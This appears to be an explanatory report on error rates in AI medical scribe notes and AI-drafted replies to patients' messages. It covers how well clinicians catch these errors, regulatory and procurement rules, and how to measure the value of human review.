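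AI scribes can attribute accurate information to the wrong person. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, a scribe listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). In the British survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of GPs who used scribes said they saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room.

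When the software generates the draft, it can change the meaning of words it transcribed correctly. One clinician in the Fox study proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected himself, but the draft recorded the splint as applied. Another draft recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet booked it. Two of the three scribes also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, presenting what patients had said as a doctor's findings.

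Doctors' edits suggest that drafts often sound too certain. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found that when clinicians replaced a passage, they added cautious wording more often than they removed it. Editing can also introduce new errors, for instance if a doctor misremembers a dose.

An error left in a note can spread after the clinician signs it. Sorin and Klang (2026) raise the concern in *AI Scribe Safety* that other staff and software will copy, summarise and code the signed note, and that other AI tools will read it. KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) describes a patient who found an incorrect diagnosis in her finished record. Her physician had not meant to add it and had not noticed it before the note became final.

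### Why omissions are harder to notice

Biro (2025) explains in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that clinicians have to recall what is missing to spot an omission, but only have to recognise a wrong statement when they read it. For example, a doctor can recognise the error if a draft wrongly says that her patient takes methadone. If the draft leaves out the patient's weight loss, nothing in the text prompts her to remember that part of the conversation.

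Fluent writing makes errors in AI scribe notes harder to catch. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner, a trade publication, that AI scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, so a note with something missing still reads coherently.

Software also has difficulty detecting omissions, even when it can check a note against the transcript instead of relying on memory. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI models both documents and asked them to find errors. They tested eight designs on pairs of notes, one clean and one flawed, and measured how reliably each design gave the flawed note a lower score. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, the designs achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it left something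 out.

Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem, but having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. One version of this method still found only 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones.

Before opening the draft, a doctor could use the method by listing the three or four things the note must contain. This would take a few seconds, and she would then check the draft against her own list. The studies here did not test this on doctors.

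Hallucinations can also be hard to spot. A patient in the Fox study said the pain "started yesterday", and the draft gave a specific calendar date. Such a detail makes a note look more careful, and a doctor would have to check the date to know whether it was right.

### Four studies of draft notes

Biro's study at the MedStar health system used scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud to two commercial AI scribes, with a researcher as the patient. The residents then checked the draft notes and found 127 errors, 88 of them omissions.

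In the UC Davis pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They assessed 356 of the drafts from their own visits by answering four questions about omissions, hallucinations, misplaced or misattributed content and bias. They also rated how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it.

Fox and colleagues used an AI model to search 565 drafts for errors. It flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to examine further. Two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, then tried to refute each one, and another model settled disagreements. They upheld 618.

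The fourth study, by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), compared notes written by AI scribes with notes written by clinicians. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five acted primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

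| Study | Drafts checked | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | 44, from scripted visits | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | 70% had at least one error |
| Taylor | 356, from real visits | The physicians who had seen the patients | 18% had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination and 5.3% an error that risked serious harm |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, from acted or written consultations | A panel of AI models | 31.3% had at least one confirmed error, and 15.4% had an omission |
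| VHA comparison | Notes by 11 scribes on five acted visits | Blinded raters | Lower quality than clinicians' notes in all five visits; no error rate |

Omissions were the most common error in the UC Davis pilot, but hallucinations were more often dangerous. Physicians rated nine of the 41 hallucinations (22%) as a serious or imminent risk, compared with seven of the 64 omissions (11%). One dangerous draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not part of the plan. Another omitted a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

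### Why the error rates differ

Much of the difference comes from how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues measured this by having the same AI model judge 1,295 of the possible errors twice. It upheld 9.3% when told to refute an error if it reasonably could, and 79% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of sampled drafts with at least one error was 27.8% under the first instruction and 96.5% under the second.

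The 31.3% in the table comes from the strict method, so it probably understates what a doctor would want to fix. Two clinicians checked samples without knowing the panel's decisions. They confirmed 32 of 33 errors the panel had upheld, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones they saw to be genuine. Clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags, so their answers don't show which standard is right.

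Strictness also affects the mix of errors. Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one scribe in the Biro study and 54% from the other, but only 23% in the Fox study. An AI model told to refute an omission can often argue that the missing fact was unimportant or appeared elsewhere in the note, but a wrong dose is much harder to dispute. The panel upheld 32.2% of the possible errors about doses and other values but only 6.1% of the possible omissions.

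The UC Davis physicians judged their own drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They probably missed some omissions for the same reason a doctor misses them before signing, which would make the 18% figure too low. They had also volunteered to try the scribe early and assessed fewer than 5% of its notes, so the notes they assessed may not represent the rest.

The error rate also depends on which consultations are used. In the Fox study, 43.4% of drafts from the recorded British consultations had a confirmed error, compared with 28.3% from the American ones and less than 20% from those the researchers had written. The scribes also had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply a name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall rate from 31.3% to 24.8%.

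### Scribes compared with clinicians

Doctors also make mistakes in the notes they write themselves, so an error rate for AI drafts does not show whether scribes make the record worse. In the VHA comparison, the largest covered here, the biggest gap between clinicians' notes and scribes' drafts was for a visit about acute low back pain, where the notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the drafts averaged 20.3. The gaps were also especially wide when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks.

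But the clinicians in that study worked from recordings and knew they were taking part in research, so they may have written more careful notes than they would at the end of a full clinic. Raters also disagree about quality. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of the scale that the VHA adapted, in which two ratings of the same emergency notes correlated at only 0.07. Small differences on this scale therefore mean little, though a gap of more than 20 points is hard to attribute to chance.

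A smaller study, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found the reverse when it compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' own notes 34.6. The scribe did better on thoroughness and organisation but slightly worse on accuracy. A scribe may therefore outscore the notes busy doctors write in practice more easily than notes written for a study.

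Fox and colleagues report that one scribe maker evaluated its own product and found hallucinations in 31% of the drafts and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Physicians may have invented something in a fifth of their notes, or the single yes-or-no question used to identify hallucinations may also have counted details they knew from elsewhere.

The VHA is expanding its use of ambient scribes without waiting for better scores. It piloted them at about 10 medical centres in late 2025 and is extending them to every facility in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026). Reddy and colleagues recommend treating the scribe's text as a draft that needs review and editing, so the safety of the expansion depends on doctors checking the notes before they sign them.

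### What doctors change before signing

At UC Davis, the scribe's maker calculated how much of each draft physicians changed, but it supplied figures for only 960 individual notes. The median change was 9% of the words, and physicians signed 14.9% of the notes without changing anything. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%.

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found that specialty did not fully explain why some clinicians edited more than others. Clinicians mostly condensed and reorganised the text. In the British survey, 41% of GPs who used scribes said they corrected nearly all of their drafts, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

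The share of words a doctor changes in an AI-drafted note is a poor measure of whether the doctor caught its errors. In a 500-word note, correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg changes one word, or 0.2% of the text. A doctor who rewrites three paragraphs in her own style may change 30% of the words and leave the wrong dose in place.

A clinician may have read a note even if they didn't edit it. The UC Davis physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so a careful reader could have signed many of them unchanged. In a separate sample, physicians changed something in 85% of notes. This is much higher than the share of drafts that raised concerns, so much of the editing was probably for style or extra detail.

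Taylor suggests that hospitals monitor heavily edited and unedited notes over time for signs that physicians have become less vigilant. A rise in unedited notes could also mean that the software has improved, so a hospital would have to check some of those notes for errors.

### Errors left in signed notes

All the error rates so far are for drafts, and little is known about the notes that doctors sign. A clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, who led a 2025 study of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examined the edited note that goes into the chart. Fox and colleagues did not measure what a signing doctor would catch, and they call such a study the obvious next step. The studies of doctors' edits compare the draft with the final note, so they show what changed but not whether the final note matches the visit.

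A rough guess from the UC Davis figures is that about 0.8% of signed notes are unedited drafts with a serious error, or about 60 in a pilot of 7,545 notes. This assumes that 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, that physicians sign 14.9% of drafts unchanged, and that the two are unrelated. The true number could be much lower, because physicians who notice a serious error will correct it. But the estimate leaves out any serious errors that physicians missed in notes they did edit.

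The pilot collected assessments and editing figures but did not report whether physicians edited the drafts in which they had found serious errors. Even that comparison would not show whether physicians ordinarily catch and fix such errors, because a physician who has just filled in a form about an error is unusually likely to fix it.

Evidence from ordinary speech recognition is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and other fields, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, speech recognition errors are mostly misheard words, which often look wrong on the page. An ambient scribe also leaves out parts of the conversation, and review is likely to catch fewer errors of that kind.

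A direct test would compare the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same visit. The earlier study of dictated notes used this method for speech recognition. For ambient scribes, a hospital would have to keep the recordings, and the doctors should not know which notes the researchers will check.

### Time saved and time needed to check

Hospitals buy scribes partly to save doctors' time, and the savings seem real but small. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) describes the gains for primary care physicians as relatively modest. The Dutch-language cardiology clinic reported about 30% less documentation time per visit, but this was a first evaluation at one site.

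A newsletter by Patel describes a study of several hospitals in which documentation time fell by 16 minutes, presumably per day of clinic, while after-hours work did not change. Only 32% of clinicians used the scribe for at least half of their visits, and clinicians saw about half an extra patient a week.

For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, saving 16 minutes a day works out to 48 seconds per note. That figure already subtracts the time doctors spent checking the drafts, but nobody recorded how carefully they checked. If they skimmed, and a proper check would have taken another 48 seconds per note, the saving would disappear.

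A proper check may take longer than that. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, editing 20 drafts a day would take 90 minutes. A doctor who takes eight minutes to write a note herself would still save 70 minutes a day, but one who takes five would save only 10. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some clinicians said that editing and proofreading offset the time they had saved.

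*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which physicians typed more and spent longer on notes with an AI scribe than with a human one. The notes made with the AI scribe were about as good as those made with a human scribe for adults, but worse for children.

Some health systems add a person to the AI drafting process. A Massachusetts system combined AI drafts with a virtual scribe, and its primary care clinicians did less work after hours and finished notes sooner, according to I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025). The study was retrospective, so other changes may have contributed. If the scribe corrected drafts before clinicians saw them, this resembles the arrangement in which transcriptionists removed most errors from dictated notes.

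AI scribes have benefits besides saving time. Doctors at the Dutch-speaking clinic made more eye contact and listened more actively once they stopped typing. Listening better may also help doctors remember more of the visit and spot omissions in the note, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors from which doctors and other health care providers could buy scribes. It gave each vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals evaluate the resulting notes. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports what those evaluators found:

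- Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of those did so in both.

All 20 vendors had at least one kind of inaccuracy. An error in either of a vendor's two notes counted, so some notes may have been accurate. If one draft in three contained an error, as in the Fox study, only about 11 of the 20 vendors would have had an error in at least one of their two notes. The Ontario recordings were probably harder, or the evaluators stricter.

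Supply Ontario approved these vendors because accuracy hardly affected their scores. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so it could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor points out that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes. If any vendor did, its scribe is less accurate than the test suggests. Ontario doctors writing in Healthy Debate (*If AI scribes were the test run*) consider this reliance on vendors' own information a more important finding than the hallucinations.

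The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the hallucinations occurred in testing and not during medical appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The test notes did not come from appointments, but Supply Ontario then approved the scribes that had produced them.

A better objection, made by the consultant Will Falk in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), is that the evaluation took place several years ago and the software has since improved. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) gives a later date, saying the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Newer scribes may well make fewer errors, but Fox and colleagues still found wrong drugs and invented examinations in drafts they collected between June and August 2026.

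Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It said the mandatory and technical criteria together already weighted them appropriately.

### Rules that require a doctor to review the note

OntarioMD, which advises the province's doctors on technology, told them to review AI scribes' notes manually, but the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had done so. The auditor recommended that vendors add this confirmation step, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether future contracts could require it.

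An attestation might remind some doctors to read the draft, but a doctor can click "I have reviewed this note" as quickly as she can sign.

A more useful screen would have the doctor confirm the details most likely to be wrong. Fox and colleagues suggest checking allergies and medicines, whether the examination took place, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave, and plans recorded as already carried out. This would take longer. The screen should leave the diagnosis blank for the doctor to fill in, because if the scribe's answer is already there, she only has to agree with it.

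Texas Senate Bill 1188 of 2025 allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all records created with it to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell patients that they use it. The rule seems to cover a scribe that suggests a diagnosis, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only summarises the conversation. The law makes the practitioner responsible for the review but doesn't set a minimum time for it or require anyone to measure how many errors the review catches.

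Regulators elsewhere rely on the same review when they decide whether a scribe is a medical device. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a device, provided a clinician reviews the summary, according to Fox and colleagues. A year earlier, NHS England had issued guidance telling health organisations to use only scribes registered as low-risk devices, the Ontario auditor notes. Australia exempts scribes that only transcribe and regulates those that add a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state.

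NHS England also requires the organisation that buys the scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit its own clinical documentation continually. The supplier's rate will mean little unless the buyer knows how errors were counted, because the choice of standard alone moved the share of faulty drafts from 28% to 97% in the Fox study. The audit could be more valuable if it compares signed notes with recordings. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to check 565 drafts, so a first pass by software is cheap. A hospital would still need people to look for omissions, and permission to send patients' conversations to the companies that run the models.

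## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

Software can draft replies to the messages patients send their clinics through an online portal between visits. A doctor checking a scribe's note can compare it with her memory of the visit, but she can check a drafted reply only against the patient's message and the medical record, both of which the software used to write the draft. The patient may then act on the reply at home, where no colleague is likely to notice a mistake.

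Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe how this worked in an early pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023:

1. A patient's message arrives, and a language model sorts it into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork.
2. A second model, GPT-4, drafts a reply using the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note.
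3. The clinician opens the message and sees the draft with it.
4. She clicks "start with draft" or "start blank reply", then edits or writes the answer and sends it.

Because the draft is already on the screen, a clinician who starts with a blank reply may still have been influenced by it.

### Four wrong drafts among 18

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited drafted replies to 18 invented messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of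 a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

In diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so it is easily mistaken for an infection, but a child can die of it without hospital treatment. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. To make it safe, a doctor had to recognise the emergency and tell the family to get the child to hospital immediately, not just shorten the draft or add a kind sentence.

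Only five of the 20 physicians caught this error. Across the four wrong drafts, 13 to 15 physicians did not adequately correct the error, according to Epocrates, and 35% to 45% sent the draft without any edits. From these figures we can work out roughly what happened to each wrong draft:

| What the physician did | Physicians, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Corrected the error | 5 to 7 |
| Edited the draft but left the error | 4 to 8 |
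| Sent the draft unedited | 7 to 9 |

Physicians caught each error 25% to 35% of the time. Only about half of those who edited a wrong draft corrected the error, so an edited reply is weak evidence that the physician found it.

After reviewing the drafts in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy. Only one physician had corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a reply that still contained an error.

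With 20 participants, these rates are imprecise, so if five catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 47%. Four errors are also too few to represent all the mistakes such software makes, and the result depends on how much correction the researchers required. As in the diagnostic trials, no real patient was at risk and no other patients were waiting. No participant worked without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 15 would have recognised the ketoacidosis from the message alone.

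### Replies that resemble the draft

A draft can change a patient's care even if everything in it is true. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, had six radiation oncologists answer questions from 100 invented cancer patients. The oncologists first wrote replies as they normally would and, in a second stage, edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them clinically acceptable.

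Replies the oncologists wrote alone averaged 34 words, AI drafts 169 and edited drafts 160. Two other physicians recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. By this measure, the edited drafts did not differ significantly from the AI drafts but differed clearly from the replies the oncologists wrote alone.

The drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse than doctors' own replies did. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to state what the doctor would do next. For example, a patient having radiotherapy might write that swallowing has become painful. Working alone, the doctor might reply, "Please come in tomorrow." The draft instead explains that soreness is common, recommends soft food and tells the patient to call if it gets worse. The doctor finds nothing false in it, changes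 a few words and sends it, so the patient stays at home even though the doctor never decided against an examination.

This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A search for factual errors would not detect it. The oncologists also agreed with one another more when they had drafts, and their kappa for clinical content rose from 0.10 to 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement). Patients could be getting more consistent care, but doctors who start from the same text will agree more whether or not the text is right.

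The oncologists' replies resembled the drafts partly because the task was to make each draft acceptable, and a doctor can accept a reply that she would not have written. The longer replies may also have been better in some respects, since a 34-word reply leaves little room to explain when a symptom becomes dangerous. The study therefore shows that drafts change the content of replies, but it does not show that patients would do worse overall.

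The oncologists judged that the draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it. The ketoacidosis and blood clot drafts in the later simulation had the same fault.

### From Stanford's pilot to the Dartmouth analysis

In Stanford's pilot, 162 clinicians used the AI drafts for an average of 20% of the replies for which one was available. The average was 44% among clinical pharmacists in primary care and 15% among primary care physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Replying took an average of 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians still reported a lower mental workload and less exhaustion, but only 73 completed both surveys and the pilot had no comparison group.

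*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to look through. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reported that UC San Diego physicians with drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies.

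A Dartmouth team presented the largest analysis, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026. The team used 146,000 conversations between primary care patients and clinicians, in which clinicians had written all the replies themselves. They trained models on most of the conversations and compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies on much smaller test sets of 100 to 300 messages each.

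The researchers estimated the editing burden by using software to match sentences in the AI draft with sentences in the doctor's reply. Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the reply has four, and two match. The doctor must delete eight sentences and add two to turn the draft into her reply, which makes ten changes. Deleting the whole draft and typing her own reply would take 14 changes, so the draft saves her four, or 29%.

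On this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%. The drafts are less useful than this figure suggests, because a doctor can instead write the reply from scratch, which in the example means typing four sentences. With the draft, she types only two sentences but also has to read ten and delete eight.

The models without adaptation to the task also included different content in their drafts than clinicians did in their replies. The table shows the share of replies containing each kind of content, with the figures for drafts averaged over three small models.

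| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plans | 19% | 82% |

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

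Dartmouth also says in its announcement that physicians may spend more time editing replies than writing them. That is plausible, but the team did not time anyone in this study and plans to do so in future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that doctors will benefit substantially only when they have to edit less than 30% of a draft.

Newer models may produce closer matches, but doctors also differ from one another. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the estimated saving was only 24%. A draft can therefore need heavy editing by this measure and still be medically sound.

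### Why doctors edit heavily and still miss errors

Judging by the Dartmouth figures, doctors would rewrite most of a draft, but the oncologists left its content largely intact. The two studies measured different things. Dartmouth compared drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing the drafts, so it estimated how much a doctor would change if she kept to her own answer. A doctor who has seen a draft may settle for it instead.

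As with scribe notes, doctors edit drafted replies for reasons besides correcting errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Much of their editing adapted general answers to local practice and to what patients expected. Telling the software what to change took less effort than editing the text directly but introduced new errors, so doctors who work this way have to check the draft again.

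Drafts that clinicians discard tend to contain more errors than those they use. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford. The model found 0.69 errors per draft in the 1,438 that clinicians had discarded and 0.27 in the 132 they had used. Incomplete answers, wrong names and a lack of empathy were all less common in the used drafts.

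Clinicians were therefore choosing better drafts, but a few subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. For example, failures to direct the patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common. Clinicians used only 132 drafts, so this is a difference of one or two drafts and could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the simulation, in which most physicians overlooked the signs of ketoacidosis.

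Suppose a doctor receives 100 drafts and discards 80 because they are too long or sound wrong. Three of the 20 she uses miss an urgent symptom, and she catches one of these errors. Two patients receive unsafe advice, even though the clinic's records make her review look careful because she rejected 80% of the drafts and edited many of the others.

### California's AI disclaimer

Since 1 January 2025, California has required clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), an email or letter must begin with a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". Legislators added the exemption for reviewed messages by amendment, according to the Medical Board of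 California (2024).

The law does not define "reviewed". It does not require the reviewer to know the patient, open the record or change anything, and it sets no standard for how many errors the review should catch. It treats a message a provider reviewed as if the provider had written it. In the simulation, a physician who read the ketoacidosis draft and sent it unchanged would probably have met the requirement. The family would then have received wrong advice under a doctor's name, without the disclaimer that might have led them to question it.

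There are sensible reasons for the exemption. It gives clinics an incentive to have someone read each message. A disclaimer on every reply would mislead patients whose doctor had rewritten most of the text, and patients might learn to ignore it, as prescribers do with drug alerts. Dropping the instructions for reaching a human is harder to justify, because they would help a patient whose doctor had missed an error.

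A later California bill, AB 1979, concerns the quality of the review. The April 2026 version required clinics to ensure that a professional used independent judgement "when reviewing and approving" a clinical decision based on software, according to the Medical Board of California's May *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The July version requires only reasonable steps to ensure that professionals keep the ability to use such judgement, according to the board's August *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The physicians in the simulation had that ability because they could rewrite any draft, but most of them still missed the errors.

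### Software that checks the drafts

The Stanford team built its error-finding model as a possible safeguard for clinicians and patients. It works in three steps:

1. The software retrieves up to five similar messages from the archive, with the replies that clinicians sent.
2. An AI model receives these examples with the new message, the draft and information from the patient's record, and decides whether the draft contains an error.
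3. If it finds one, it classifies the error using a list of 59 types and explains its reasoning.

The past replies give the checker some information about how the clinic handles similar problems. To test the checker, a physician reviewed 100 messages and labelled 102 errors. The checker identified 59 of them, a sensitivity of 58%, and raised 75 false alarms, so its positive predictive value was 44%. Without the retrieved replies, its sensitivity was 29% and its positive predictive value was 23%. The checker often missed violations of the clinic's own procedures, and many of those procedures were unwritten.

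We can't conclude from the 58% that the checker is better than the physicians in the simulation, who caught about a third of the errors, because the errors were different. Many at Stanford concerned tone or clarity. Half the messages in the sample had a flagged error, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary use. One physician supplied the correct answers, although doctors often disagree about what a good reply should contain.

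The study did not show the warnings to clinicians who were answering messages, so their effect on how many errors clinicians catch is unknown. Doctors may start to dismiss the warnings, since more than half are false. They may also assume that a draft without a warning is safe, although the checker missed 42% of the errors. The software could instead hold back drafts with suspected errors and leave the doctor to write those replies herself. After a false alarm, she would then have to write a reply without a draft, but no warning would interrupt her.

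Seegmiller and colleagues suggest giving doctors short prompts instead of a finished reply when clinicians tend to disagree about what to write. For the woman with nausea, the screen might read "Ask about pregnancy?" The doctor would save less time but would have to decide what to tell the patient before there was any text to approve.

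## Measuring what clinician review adds

In the experiment on patient messages, physicians caught about a third of the errors in AI drafts. To decide whether this review is worth keeping, a clinic also needs to know how often the software is wrong, how often physicians make a good draft worse, and how long they spend reading.

The value of a review is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the same output had been used without review. Without a reviewer, a drafted note would enter the record as written, a suggested triage level would stand, and a sepsis alert would start treatment automatically. Measuring the value of the software requires a different comparison, between care with the software and care without it. For example, a hospital could find that its AI scribe saves time but that doctors' checks of the notes achieve nothing.

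How much a review adds also depends on what later checks would catch. If a doctor corrects a wrong dose that the pharmacist would have caught an hour later, her review saves the pharmacist a phone call but probably doesn't prevent any harm to the patient.

### Net errors prevented per 1,000 outputs

Let *e* again be the error rate and *c* the catch rate, and let *w* be the wrong-correction rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. Then:

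net errors prevented per 1,000 outputs = 1000 × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*]

Suppose a doctor corrects 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 1% of correct ones.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Software wrong 5% of the time | Software wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong drafts she corrects | 15 | 3 |
| Correct drafts | 950 | 990 |
| Correct drafts she spoils | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Net errors prevented | 5.5 | −6.9 |

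The clinician is equally careful in both columns, but with the better software she introduces more errors than she removes. She removes as many as she introduces when the software is wrong about 3.2% of the time. A clinic could therefore have her read only the kinds of draft that are wrong more often than that, such as those that mention a new drug.

Sepsis alerts are wrong far more often than AI drafts. Providers at Johns Hopkins evaluated about 28,000 alerts and dismissed about 15,400 wrong ones and 2,200 right ones. Compared with treating every flagged patient, their review prevented a net 470 errors per 1,000 alerts.

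### Weighting errors and counting time

Counting errors gives a misspelt name the same weight as a tenfold overdose. A hospital can instead score each error by the harm it could cause and add up the scores. If the three errors the doctor catches with the better software are wrong doses worth 10 points each, and the 9.9 she introduces are clumsy phrases worth one point each, her review lowers the total score by about 20 points.

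Weighting errors by their harm can also make a useful review look harmful. The Johns Hopkins providers dismissed seven wrong alerts for every right one. If missing a case of sepsis is more than seven times as harmful as treating someone needlessly, their review appears to have done more harm than automatic treatment would have. This calculation counts every right alert they dismissed as a missed case, but a provider can still recognise the sepsis later, so the true break-even ratio is probably higher than seven.

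Catch rates should also be calculated separately for each level of error severity, because a doctor who corrects every typing error but misses every wrong dose may have a high overall rate.

The time review takes is easier to calculate. At one minute each, reading 1,000 drafts takes nearly 17 hours. With the less accurate software, that is about three hours for each net error prevented, which may be worthwhile if the errors are wrong doses. A hospital should compare this with what else the doctor could have done in that time.

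### What each study design can measure

Most hospitals already have logs of edits and overrides, but logs give only the total number of changes. The other designs take more work.

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and override logs | How often reviewers change the output | Whether the changes were right |
| Seeded errors in live work | Catch rate for the kinds of error planted | How often the software errs by itself |
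| Silent mode | The software's error rate | How reviewers would respond |
| Blinded re-reading | Error rate, catch rate and wrong-correction rate in a sample | Effects on patients |
| Trial with clinician-alone, AI-alone and combined arms | Overall effect of the review and of the software | Which errors reviewers caught |

A hospital could seed errors in live work by having the software change one detail, such as a dose, in an occasional draft and record the change. The system would have to hold each altered note after the doctor signs it, until someone restored the original. This is riskier than an experiment with invented patients, because a doctor might act on the wrong dose before someone corrects it. But it measures how often doctors catch errors on an ordinary afternoon, when they are tired and other patients are waiting.

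In blinded re-reading, an independent clinician receives the draft and the signed version in random order, with a recording of the visit or other evidence of what happened. She marks the errors in each without knowing which one the doctor signed. An error found only in the draft counts as a catch, and an error found only in the signed version counts as a wrong correction.

This method needs large samples when errors are rare. If 1,000 drafts contain 10 wrong ones and doctors correct three, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. If researchers instead seed the drafts with 50 errors and doctors catch 15, the range narrows to 18% to 45%.

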